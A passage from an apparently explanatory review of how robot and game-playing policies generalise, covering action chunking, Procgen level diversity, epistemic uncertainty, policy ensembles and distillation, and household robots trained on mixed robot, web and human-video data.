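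The deviation grew mostly in the first few steps and then levelled off. In most of these states, then, errors neither shrank, as assumed, nor kept growing exponentially. The deviation seldom shrank even when the policy received a new observation after every step, which is consistent with policies learning little about recovery from clean demonstrations. Goyal introduced only one error at a time, so the measurements don't show how repeated errors add up.

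Chunking may also work for reasons other than stability. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunking with *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier, when fewer errors had accumulated. They proved that, in smooth deterministic systems, a delay gives the same bound on compounding error as a chunk, so making fewer decisions can't be the main reason chunks help.

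Delays also help a policy imitate pauses. People opening a drawer often pause briefly after gripping the handle. A policy whose only input is the present scene can't determine how long it has waited, but one whose input is the scene from before the pause can learn when to pull.

| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
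| Moving a can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Hanging up a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

A fixed delay was not always enough, but choosing the delay at random at each step came close to chunking or beat it. Lazzati and colleagues think that random delays and chunking both combine several slightly different predictors, as an ensemble does. They found the same pattern on a real robot arm that put a carrot in a bowl, took bread out of a toaster and placed sushi in a cup, with 50 trials per policy on each task. But at higher control rates of 50 to 60 actions a second, delayed policies could not match chunking.

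Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) emphasise the demonstrator's memory even more in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. In four simulated tasks, they replaced human demonstrators with programs or trained policies whose actions depended only on what the learner could see. Policies trained on these demonstrations did best when they looked again after every, or nearly every, action. In a furniture-assembly task, adding pauses and hidden plans to the program made it useful again to carry out longer chunks of actions without looking.

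Compounding error still mattered when data were scarce. With only 100 demonstrations of furniture assembly, a chunk of four actions worked best even without hidden plans. With 200 or more, adding data changed the best chunk length only slightly. Zeng and colleagues suggest that scarce data may also explain the tool-hanging result of Zhang and colleagues, who also used 100 demonstrations.

They also tried a variant of DAgger, in which a person marks the moment a failed attempt went wrong and the expert takes over from there. Three rounds of 40 corrections fixed many missed insertions but did not stop the robot from endlessly realigning a table leg, because the corrections contained the same pauses and repeated movements as the original demonstrations.

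Giving the policy more memory worked better. Zeng and colleagues increased the number of recent observations from two to eight on two real two-armed tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a tight bag. The best chunk length fell from eight actions to two, and the success rate rose. Each setting had only 20 trials, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the direction matches the simulations. With more memory, a policy can respond to new observations more often and correct its errors sooner.

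## How the number and variety of training environments matter

A policy that corrects its errors can finish a long task of the kind it has practised, but its ability to handle a new version, such as an unfamiliar maze, depends largely on how many versions it trained on. Video games with levels generated by a program are well suited to measuring this, because researchers can produce as many levels as they need and keep some back for testing.

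### Overfitting to levels in Procgen

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen partly because an agent playing an Atari game meets nearly identical screens in every episode and may memorise a route instead of learning the game. Procgen has 16 games, including mazes, platform games and space shooters. A program chooses each level's layout, how its objects look, and where and when enemies appear. The agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel image and chooses among 15 actions. The levels are deterministic, so an agent could in principle memorise a list of moves for each one.

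For each game, the researchers made training sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels. They trained PPO for 200 million steps on each set and tested it on other levels. In almost every game, agents trained on the small sets overfitted, doing much better on the training levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Every agent trained for the same total number of steps, from two million per level with 100 levels down to 2,000 per level with 100,000, so the improvement came from variety and not from longer training. The improvement also fits the Occam bound, in which n is the number of levels.

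In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the training set was large enough. In supervised learning, by contrast, adding examples usually makes a training set harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difference to an implicit curriculum, in which levels vary in difficulty and what an agent learns on the easier ones helps it with the harder ones. This requires the agent to generalise from one training level to another.

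Another experiment showed that training scores can be misleading. Agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels, starting each episode on the first level, advancing when they finished one, and stopping at the first failure. They seldom got past the twentieth level. In most games they became competent on the first several levels, but tests on randomly drawn levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Training on an ordinary Atari game is similar to training on the fixed sequence, so a high Atari score alone is weak evidence that an agent has learned a reusable skill.

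Larger networks generalised better. The researchers made a standard image-processing network two and four times as wide, which multiplied its parameters by about four and 16. The wider networks learned faster and, after training on 500 levels, scored higher on new ones. A smaller network often used for Atari almost completely failed to learn. If extra parameters mainly made memorising easier, the wider networks should have done worse on new levels.

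### Where results stand in 2026

Researchers still use Procgen, usually on the easy setting with the standard 200 training levels, as in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). Recent studies differ in games, training budgets and scoring rules, so their results don't combine into one current score for all 16 games.

Ordinary training still overfits to 200 levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO on eight ProcGen games and compared it with random play on the same levels. After eight million steps, five of the eight policies were clearly better than random play on new levels. In Heist, where the agent collects keys to open locks, the policy's average return on new levels was 2.88, compared with 3.15 for random play. Training for 25 million steps raised the return on the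 training levels to 6.94, about twice that of random play, but didn't raise the return on new levels. These training runs were fairly short, so they show how standard PPO performs with limited training, not the best it can do.

A much larger supply of levels still helps. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained PPO agents on generated levels of *Super Mario Bros.* and tested them on 1,000 new ones. Agents called runners earned rewards only for progress and for finishing. Killers also earned rewards for defeating enemies, and collectors for picking up coins and other items. The table gives the share of new levels the agents won.

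| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

The killer may have declined because it got too little practice on each level. Every agent trained for the same number of steps, so those with 50,000 levels visited each one less often, and fighting enemies may take more practice than running past them. The scores are also higher than the agents' win rates per attempt, because a level counts as won if any of ten attempts succeeds. If every level were equally hard, an agent that won only about 18% of its attempts would score 85.5%.

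The number of levels is also only a rough measure of variety, since all the Mario levels came from one generator. More levels from the same generator can't help a policy learn a distinction that is absent from all of them. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so a policy can't learn from more levels whether to head for the coin or for that end.

### Limited training hides information

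Overfitting is only part of what makes generalisation difficult. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent with limited training should act differently on new levels than on familiar ones, even if the screen shows everything it needs to know.

One example is a robot that feeds otters and has to find their enclosure in a new zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure, or look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so following the map is optimal there. In new zoos, it will misread some maps. If it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, looking through the windows would work better, even though that was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

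Many possible environments are consistent with everything the agent experienced in training, and in a new level the agent has to act without knowing which of them it is in. Ghosh and colleagues therefore model each test episode as a random draw from these environments, weighted by how probable each one is given the training data. If those probabilities are right, a policy's average return over the draws equals its expected return at test time. The best policy for new levels is then the best policy for a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which part of the situation is hidden from the agent. Ghosh and colleagues call this one the *epistemic POMDP* because the partial observability comes from the agent's lack of knowledge.

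### Two doors

Suppose each level has two doors with a goal behind one of them, and a picture on the wall that shows which one. An agent trained on a few levels can memorise the right door for each picture. In a new level with an unfamiliar picture, it can infer only that the goal is behind the left door with probability 0.6. It may keep trying doors until it finds the goal.

A policy that is optimal on the training levels always picks the same door for a given picture. It never needed to switch during training because its first choice was always right. In this example it picks the left door, which succeeds at once in 60% of such levels. In the other 40%, it keeps trying the left door and never succeeds.

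A policy without memory does better if it chooses at random. If it goes left with probability q on each try, it needs 1/q tries on average when the goal is on the left and 1/(1 − q) when it is on the right. The overall average is

0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q).

The average number of tries is smallest when q/(1 − q) = √(0.6/0.4), which gives q ≈ 0.55 and an average of 1.98 tries. Tossing a coin takes 2 tries on average, so the best random policy is only slightly better. An overconfident policy that goes left 99% of the time is much worse, taking about 41 tries on average.

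An agent that remembers which door failed can try the other one. It needs one try with probability 0.6 and two with probability 0.4, for an average of 1.4 tries.

If the agent had only one try, always going left would be best. Image classification allows only one try, which is why a classifier should give its most probable answer. To see what happens when a policy can try again, Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN to label pictures of clothing, with up to 20 guesses per picture. On new pictures, it kept repeating its first wrong answer. Two variants did equally well in training but better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from most to least probable.

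A policy can therefore be optimal on every training level and still perform poorly on new ones. Sometimes the right action for an uncertain agent isn't optimal in any of the environments it might be in. Suppose one button adds 1 point and another subtracts 2, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Pressing the button that adds a point is optimal in either case, but a random press loses half a point on average, so an agent without memory should press neither. The agent should act decisively in familiar situations and randomise only where it is unsure, so adding the same amount of randomness everywhere isn't a general solution either.

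Keshari's measurements are consistent with this argument. In Miner, the trained policies averaged 5.93 on new levels when they drew each action from their own probabilities, but only 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, which was below the 1.17 scored by random play. In a game without chance, a policy without memory that always takes its most probable action will loop forever if it returns to an earlier state. Keshari considers repeated failure of this kind a plausible cause but didn't isolate it. In Fruitbot, however, the policies scored higher when they always took the most probable action, at 25.79 against 22.89.

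This choice also affects published results. Keshari inspected twelve Procgen codebases and found that eleven test on new levels. All eleven draw actions at random for their policy gradient agents, but in nine the evaluation code does not set this explicitly, so the size of a reported generalisation gap can depend on a default.

### Ensembles and experts with less information

If an agent should randomise where it is unsure, it needs a way to detect uncertainty. LEEP, a method by Ghosh and colleagues, uses disagreement between four policies, each trained with PPO on a different but overlapping sample of the training levels. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. If two policies give left a probability of 0.9 and the other two give right 0.9, the combined policy is equally likely to go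 left or right. A penalty keeps each policy close to the combined one during training.

With 200 training levels, LEEP scored significantly higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on Bigfish. Its generalisation gap was smaller than PPO's in all four. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the random policy it started from, while LEEP avoided the decline. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty did better than PPO in Maze but not as well as LEEP, so having several policies explains only part of the gain. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a few policies represent the agent's uncertainty crudely.

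Demonstrations can also include the searching that an uncertain agent needs to do. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, a 2025 paper on robotic manipulation and video games, compares policies trained to imitate a fully informed expert with policies trained to imitate a "blindfolded" expert, who lacks some of the information about the task. The video game experiments used 4,000 demonstrations on 200 levels of Maze and Heist. Both kinds of policy came close to the maximum score on the training levels. On new levels, the policy that imitated the blindfolded expert kept improving with further training, while the other got slightly worse. A fully informed expert goes straight to the goal, so those demonstrations contain little about what to do when the way is unclear.

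### Distillation after training

Building an ensemble takes less computation if you train one policy, the teacher, and then train several new networks, the students, to reproduce its behaviour (*policy distillation*). The final policy averages the students' outputs.

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound on how far such an ensemble falls short of optimal on new situations. It applies when the new situations are transformed versions of the training ones, such as rotations, and it assumes infinitely wide networks. Apart from a common factor, the bound has the form

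κC₁ + C₂/√N,

where N is the number of students, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and κ measures how far a new situation can be from the nearest one in training. Adding students shrinks only the second term. Reducing the first requires more varied training data.

Experiments with ordinary networks were consistent with this. The task was to move a simulated robot arm's hand to a target. In training, the arm's shoulder was at one of a few evenly spaced points on a circle around the target, and in the test it could be anywhere on the circle. With four training positions, the return on new positions was 0.78 for one student, 0.86 for ten and 0.98 for 100. With one student, it was 0.39 for two training positions, 0.78 for four and 1.11 for eight. Going from four training positions to eight therefore raised the return more than going from one student to 100.

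Training can become more varied without new environments. In a harder version of the task, the arm also started in different poses. Adding random starting poses in the same four training environments raised the single student's test return from 0.39 to 0.49. Poses chosen to match the task's symmetry did no better, at 0.48.

Distillation also helped in Four Rooms, a MiniGrid world where the original policy had a return of 0.92 in training and 0.74 on new layouts. Ten students did significantly better than the original on new layouts when the teacher's demonstrations began from a wide range of starting points. Collecting these demonstrations took about 12% more environment steps than training the teacher. Weltevrede and colleagues also tried data in which half the actions came from a policy that only explored. Students trained to match the teacher's action probabilities could still learn from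 the extra states, but students trained by behaviour cloning copied the exploratory actions too and did much worse.

### Curricula of generated levels

An agent learns little from levels that are far too easy or far too hard, so a larger supply of levels is more useful if training selects from it. Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, tested this without giving the agent access to the real game during training. They first used a million recorded steps from 200 levels of each game to train a *world model*, a network that predicts the next screen from previous screens and actions. Separate networks predicted rewards and the ends of episodes. The agent then practised in the sequences these networks generated.

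For half of its practice, the agent started from random recorded screens and played for a random number of steps. For the other half, it mostly returned to starting points where it had done better than its value estimates predicted, which suggests that it still had something to learn there. Early in training on CoinRun, the sequences selected this way were about as long as randomly selected ones, but later they tended to be longer.

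On new levels of seven Procgen games, the resulting agents scored between 17% and 47% higher than the best method that learned directly from the recordings. Most of the improvement came from the curriculum, which selected what the agents practised. Agents that practised in the same world model from randomly chosen starts did slightly better than the best direct method in four games, equalled it in one and did slightly worse in two. Adding the curriculum raised their scores by 16% to 41%.

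These scores are averages of only three runs per game, and some are low. In Heist, the curriculum agent earned 2.91, less than the 3.15 that Keshari measured for random play, though the two studies may have used different game settings. In Miner, it earned 5.61, far above the 1.17 for random play. The world model also learned from the same 200 levels, so the variety in the agent's practice was limited to what the model could generate from them.

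### When variety transfers and when it hurts

Procgen and Mario vary the levels within a game, whereas *Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares whole categories of task, using 179 generated environments for models that process images and text. The researchers trained a separate model on each of six categories of visual problem, holding out two environments per category, then tested each model on the held-out environments from all six. The table shows how many points each kind of training added to or subtracted from the untrained model's score out of 100.

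| Trained on | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

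Meng and colleagues add up the gains in each row and call the total *transfer breadth*. It is highest for Cognition, at 33.1, and lowest for Geometry, at 17.1. They suggest that Cognition tasks, such as mentally rotating objects and completing patterns, involve many skills, whereas most Geometry tasks require only estimating one quantity from a picture. A model trained on Geometry may therefore answer too quickly when a problem needs several steps. The number of environments can't explain much of the difference, since Cognition has ten and Geometry has eight.

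The ranking is less certain than it looks because the totals include the gain in the category the model trained on. Without that gain, Algorithmic training comes first with 27.8 and Cognition drops to fifth with 16.4, partly because Cognition was among the easiest categories to improve on with any training. Geometry remains last with 10.5. The evidence that Geometry training transfers poorly is therefore stronger than the evidence that Cognition training transfers best. The researchers also didn't vary a category's diversity while keeping everything else the same, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

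Transfer between games that take many moves was more uneven. Training on Minesweeper raised the score on FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, from 0.3 to 45.3. Training on FrozenLake itself raised that score to 97.7 but lowered the score on the number-sliding game 2048 from 0.2 to −2.5. Meng and colleagues suspect that the cautious, local moves that work in FrozenLake are wrong for 2048, where every move shifts the whole board.

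Training data can also lack variety in a way that a designer can correct. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, July 2026) returns to the simulated arm, this time learning from a fixed set of recordings. Methods for such data are usually pessimistic, meaning that they underestimate the value of actions the recordings don't cover. The paper proves, for very wide networks and under conditions on symmetry, that even extreme pessimism need not harm generalisation if it is the same across equivalent situations. Many researchers had assumed that too much pessimism was harmful. Milder pessimism that differs between equivalent situations can be much worse.

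In one experiment, the researchers trained networks on artificially pessimistic values. When the pessimism was the same for every rotation of the arm, the test return stayed at 0.99 even with errors ten times the maximum return. When it differed between rotations, the test return fell to 0.23.

Real recordings can easily create such differences. The researchers recorded a mixture of good and bad play, with the arm at only one shoulder position. Ordinary training on these recordings gave a test return of 0.34. Adding copies rotated by multiples of 90 degrees raised it to 0.68, and a *consistency loss*, which penalises the policy for choosing different actions in the original and rotated versions, raised it to 0.96. When the recordings contained only poor play, the consistency loss raised the return from 0.32 to 0.85. This was a single simulated task, and the researchers knew in advance that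 rotation shouldn't matter. The designers of a kitchen robot seldom know every difference between kitchens that the robot can safely ignore.

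## Robots in homes and tasks they were not trained on

Software can't generate real kitchens, and recording a robot in one takes equipment and a skilled operator. Robot developers therefore get most of the variety in their training data from other sources, including different robots, web images and recordings of people. Since 2025, several companies have reported that robots trained on such mixtures can work in homes they have never been in. Some of the evidence comes from controlled comparisons, but much of it is demonstrations. Epoch AI, a research group, warned in a 2026 review that most demonstrations show robots fine-tuned for a specific task in a specific setting, so a successful demonstration doesn't necessarily mean that the skill transfers.

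### From camera images to motor commands

Many of these robots use a *vision-language-action model* (VLA). Developers start with a vision-language network, which has learned from web data to connect pictures with text, and train it further on robot recordings until it can output movements as well as words. π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, controls a two-armed wheeled robot in four steps.

1. The network takes in the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "clean the kitchen".
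2. It outputs a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate".
3. A smaller network attached to it, the *action expert*, converts the images and the subtask into a chunk of 50 actions, which covers one second.
4. Simple controllers move the arms and wheels towards the positions and speeds in the chunk. No separate program plans a path or checks for collisions.

If o is what the robot observes, ℓ the instruction, s the subtask and a the chunk of actions, the policy splits into two parts:

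π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(s | o, ℓ) × π(a | o, s).

Because of this split, different data can improve different parts. A picture of an unmade bed, labelled "pick up the pillow", helps the network choose subtasks, although it contains no movement. A fixed arm in a laboratory can supply examples of picking things up, even if it was never given the task of cleaning a kitchen.

The actions come from behaviour cloning, which has a problem when people do the same thing in different ways. If half the demonstrators grasp a cup from the left and half from the right, a network that predicts the average movement will knock the cup over. The action expert avoids averaging by using *flow matching*. In training, it receives a blend of the recorded action a and random noise ω,

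τa + (1 − τ)ω,

with τ between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the difference ω − a. If the recorded value for one joint is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and τ is 0.5, the expert receives 0.2 and should predict −1.2. To produce a new action, it starts from pure noise and subtracts a tenth of its predicted difference in each of ten steps, which in this example takes −0.4 to 0.8. Different starting noise can lead to a grasp from the left or from the right, but rarely to one in between.

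### What each kind of data contributed to π0.5

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. These recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from fixed arms in many other homes, various robots in laboratories, web images with captions or questions, and written descriptions of subtasks.

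The researchers then took the robots to three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Most of these tasks took two to five minutes. The robots succeeded consistently over ten trials per task, though not every time. They kept having trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and sometimes a robot opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly while putting things away. These trials were a demonstration, since only the home varied. The researchers ran controlled comparisons in mock kitchens and bedrooms, which were also new to the robots.

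One comparison varied the number of training homes from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of distinct training samples the same. Performance on four household tasks generally rose with the number of homes. With 104 homes, the model did about as well in unfamiliar test rooms as a model trained on recordings from those rooms.

Pretraining on the other data sources was essential to this result. Performance was much worse when the researchers trained only on the mobile robots' recordings from the 104 homes, and also when they trained only on recordings from the test rooms themselves.

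The researchers also removed one source at a time and asked the robot to move a named object into a drawer or sink. Physical Intelligence's summary of the work, *π0.5* (2025), gives the success rates.

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

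The two columns cover different objects, so results can be compared only within a column. Web data made a difference only for unfamiliar kinds of object, presumably because the web contains pictures and names of things that the robots never handled. Recordings from the fixed arms made the largest difference in both columns. Without them, the robot went for the right object only 33% of the time when its kind was unfamiliar, so these recordings helped it identify the target as well as grasp it.

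Removing web data from the whole model had no significant effect on the complete household tasks, but web data did matter when the researchers varied only the part that chooses subtasks. Replacing that part with GPT-4, a general-purpose language model without robot training, gave the worst results. Skipping the written subtask reduced performance only slightly as long as the training data had included subtasks, which suggests that learning to name the next step also improves the network's movements.

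### Learning from good and bad attempts

Larger robot datasets tend to include more clumsy attempts, and behaviour cloning copies those too. Physical Intelligence's next major test of generalisation, π0.7, came out in April 2026 and uses labels to deal with this.

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues label each recording with its duration, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in the segment. These labels are part of the prompt during training. In use, the prompt always asks for quality 5, no mistakes and a duration typical of the fastest attempts. The model can therefore learn from bad attempts without reproducing them when asked for a good one. Bad attempts are useful because they include situations that clean demonstrations miss.

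A controlled experiment supports using the labels. The researchers took their recordings of people operating a robot to fold T-shirts and shorts, sorted them by speed and quality, and trained models from scratch on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. With labels, performance kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality fell, whereas adding the worse recordings could lower performance when the labels were left out.

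In another controlled comparison, removing the fifth of the robot data with the most diverse tasks hurt performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random fifth. Both models had the same amount of data, so the difference must come from which recordings the researchers removed.

### Folding shirts with an unfamiliar robot

Researchers tested π0.7 on folding T-shirts with two UR5e industrial arms. Its training data included other tasks on these arms, but no laundry. All its T-shirt-folding data came from other robots, mostly a pair of light arms with a shorter reach and much less inertia. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts, with help from a second network that generated pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

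Human operators of the light arms often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. With the UR5e arms, π0.7 instead gripped the cloth vertically, which better suits those arms' position and shape. It can't have produced this grip by replaying the movements in the folding data.

For comparison, ten experienced operators controlled the UR5e arms remotely. They averaged 375 hours of experience with various robots, but none had folded a shirt with these arms. Each made three attempts without practice, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time. On average, they completed slightly more of the task than the robot, 90.9% compared with 85.6%. The similar success rates show that the task was hard and that the robot did it well for a first attempt, but not that it matches a practised operator. The paper doesn't report how many attempts the robot made.

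The shirt test demonstrates transfer but doesn't show what made it possible, because the researchers didn't retrain π0.7 without particular sources of training data. Earlier models did worse, but they differed from π0.7 in several ways at once.

### The air fryer

When the researchers asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions like "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The researchers then used instructions from several coached attempts to train the part of the system that chooses subtasks. The robot could then do the task on its own about as well as with a coach, although nobody had recorded any new movements for it.

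Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a long search of the training data for related examples found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some recordings in DROID, a public dataset made with a different arm. The company describes all of these as quite different from what its robot did, and concludes that the model combined skills from separate sources.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes that description. In the DROID clip, the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. Putting a sweet potato inside is nearly the same task, so the model may have recalled a similar episode. The same doubt applies to language models when their training text contains close copies of the test questions.

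Ai and colleagues concede that in a dataset this large and varied, it is hard to tell which tasks are really new, because related skills may appear under another label or as part of another job. They argue that compositional generalisation consists of "remixing" such pieces, and that the practical benefit is the same whether a behaviour is entirely new or a combination of old ones.

That answer is reasonable if the goal is only to cook a sweet potato. It is less useful for predicting how the robot will handle an appliance with no close match in the data, where recall would fail but recombination might work. The experiment on task variety doesn't settle which of the two the robot relies on either, because the diverse fifth of the data may have included close matches to the test tasks. Retraining the model without the air-fryer recordings would be a more direct test.

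Better evidence of recombination comes from tasks that contradict the training data. The data contained many examples of robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but none of moving it from a microwave to a fridge. It also contained many examples of robots putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub, and the researchers asked the robot to swap the two. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors at both reversed tasks, though the microwave task depended on the generated pictures. Recalling a whole familiar episode would have produced the wrong result. The individual movements may still have been familiar, so these tests are evidence that the model can recombine known skills, but they provide little evidence about whether it can learn new ones. Ai and colleagues put success at 60% to 80% for unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot, and often above 90% for tasks in the training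 data.

### Helix 2.5 and ACT-2

Other companies rely more heavily on recordings of people, who already do housework in millions of different homes. According to *Project Go-Big*, the humanoid robot maker Figure trained an earlier version of its Helix model to navigate cluttered homes using only video filmed from people's own viewpoint, with no robot demonstrations.

In September 2026, Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 homes it hadn't trained in. Pretraining on human behaviour raised the share of tasks the robot completed in full from 9% to 56%. Both versions used the same task data, so the comparison separates the effect of pretraining from that of practice on the task, which makes it much more informative than a video of one successful run. If each version had made one attempt per home, chance would typically shift the difference by about 10 points, far less than the 47 observed. The result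 doesn't show which features of the human data helped, and the robot still needs someone nearby because it leaves 44% of its tasks unfinished.

Robots can be much more reliable on narrower tasks. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that the company's home robot folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%, in homes that had supplied no fine-tuning data. The garments ranged from XXS to 8XL and started in baskets, in piles on a bed or on the floor. The test excluded socks and underwear from the start. The median time for a successful fold was 2 minutes 13 seconds. The company fixed the grading rules in advance and a second annotator reviewed every grade, but all the graders worked within the company's own process.

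Sunday reports a standard error of 0.3 percentage points for the success rate. That figure is correct if all 785 attempts are independent, but attempts in the same home share a bed, a room and lighting, much as frames from one Procgen level share a layout. Sunday doesn't state how many homes it used.

A controlled experiment by Sunday is more useful for explaining the result. The company pretrained versions of ACT-2 on different amounts of data from people wearing sensors, then gave every version the same further training on folding. It tested each version in the settings used for that further training and in new ones, measuring each success rate over 50 attempts.

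| Share of pretraining data | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without pretraining, the robot learned to fold laundry almost perfectly where it had practised and failed nearly everywhere else. Most of the improvement from pretraining came with the first eighth of the data. In a separate set of tests, pretraining on an eighth of the data selected for quality gave a success rate of 75.6%, compared with 43.8% for an eighth sampled uniformly.

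Sunday also reports that four copies of the pretrained model each learned a different folding technique from a single demonstration and then used it on a garment they hadn't practised with. The result is impressive, but four techniques are too few to estimate how often one demonstration is enough.

### How recordings of people might help a robot

A human hand doesn't look or move like a robot's gripper, so it isn't obvious why video of hands should help a robot. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues studied this in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* by treating people as one more type of robot. People wore cameras on their heads and wrists while they did a task. Software tracked their hands in three dimensions and converted the position of the palm and two fingers into the kind of movement command a robot arm receives. The researchers didn't estimate how far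 a hand was open, so the model had to learn from robot data alone when to close its gripper.

Researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts of human data and the most closely related robot data. They used three to five hours of human recordings for each of four main tasks, and each test included something that only the human data covered. Success at tidying a spice rack in a new home rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. The score for clearing a table with new objects rose from 53 to 63. The robots had learned to put eggs in cartons but not to sort them by colour, and the human recordings raised sorting accuracy from 57% to 78%.

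The human recordings helped more when the models had been pretrained on more varied robot data. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) compares models pretrained on different shares of the company's robot data, each fine-tuned with and without the human recordings. In the egg task, models fine-tuned only on robot data stopped improving once pretraining included about 60% of the data, while those also fine-tuned on human recordings kept improving.

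The proposed explanation concerns how the network represents images internally. With little or no robot pretraining, it used quite different features for human and robot images. As pretraining became more varied, these features increasingly overlapped, even though the human recordings stayed the same and were used only for fine-tuning.

Overlap could help because the network uses the same parameters for both kinds of data. If it represents a hand reaching for a brown egg and a gripper reaching for one in similar ways, an update that improves its prediction for the hand will also change what it does with the gripper. If the representations are separate, the same update may improve only its predictions for hands. The comparison is good evidence that varied pretraining makes human data more useful, but the evidence that overlap is the reason is weaker, because it is a correlation and two-dimensional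 plots of the features.

### Models that also predict video

Some developers build *world-action models* by taking a network pretrained to generate video and training it to predict both the upcoming frames and the robot's actions. The idea is that predicting how a scene will change should help a robot choose the movements that change it. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared one such model with a VLA, keeping the robot data the same while increasing the human recordings from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours.

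| | VLA | World-action model |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in error when predicting a real robot's wrist position | 20.2% | 18.8% |
| Fall in the same error for a simulated robot | 14.6% | 9.6% |
| Simulated task success with 1% of the human data | 38.3% | 39.6% |
| Simulated task success with all the human data | 43.8% | 45.4% |

The first two rows measure how well the models predicted recorded movements, without running a robot. The success rates each come from 240 attempts at simulated kitchen tasks, after further training on the simulated robot. A rise of five or six points over that many attempts could be chance, though it is more credible because both models improved. The world-action model's lead of 1.6 points is too small to mean much.

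The experiments isolate the effect of adding human data within each model. The comparison between the two models is less controlled, because the world-action model's video network had 14 billion parameters and the VLA's vision-language network had 4 billion. Doubling the vision-language network to 8 billion parameters hardly changed how much the VLA gained from human data, but the world-action model gained much less with a different video network of 5 billion parameters. A strong underlying network therefore seems to matter more for the world-action model than for the VLA, though the two video networks differed in more than size.

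The study also shows that human recordings can help without overlap, though overlap may still contribute in VLAs. As human data increased, the VLA's features for people and robots moved closer together, as Kareer and colleagues had also found. The world-action model's predictions improved even though its features did not move closer together. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a network that generates the next frame must keep track of whether it contains a hand or a gripper, while one that only outputs movements can ignore the difference.

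More human data consistently improved both models' predictions of where the wrist goes, but didn't reliably improve their predictions of the wrist's rotation or the fingertips' positions. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because of errors in tracking people's hands from video and differences in how human hands and robot fingers keep hold of an object.

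## What pretraining and reinforcement learning each contribute in language models

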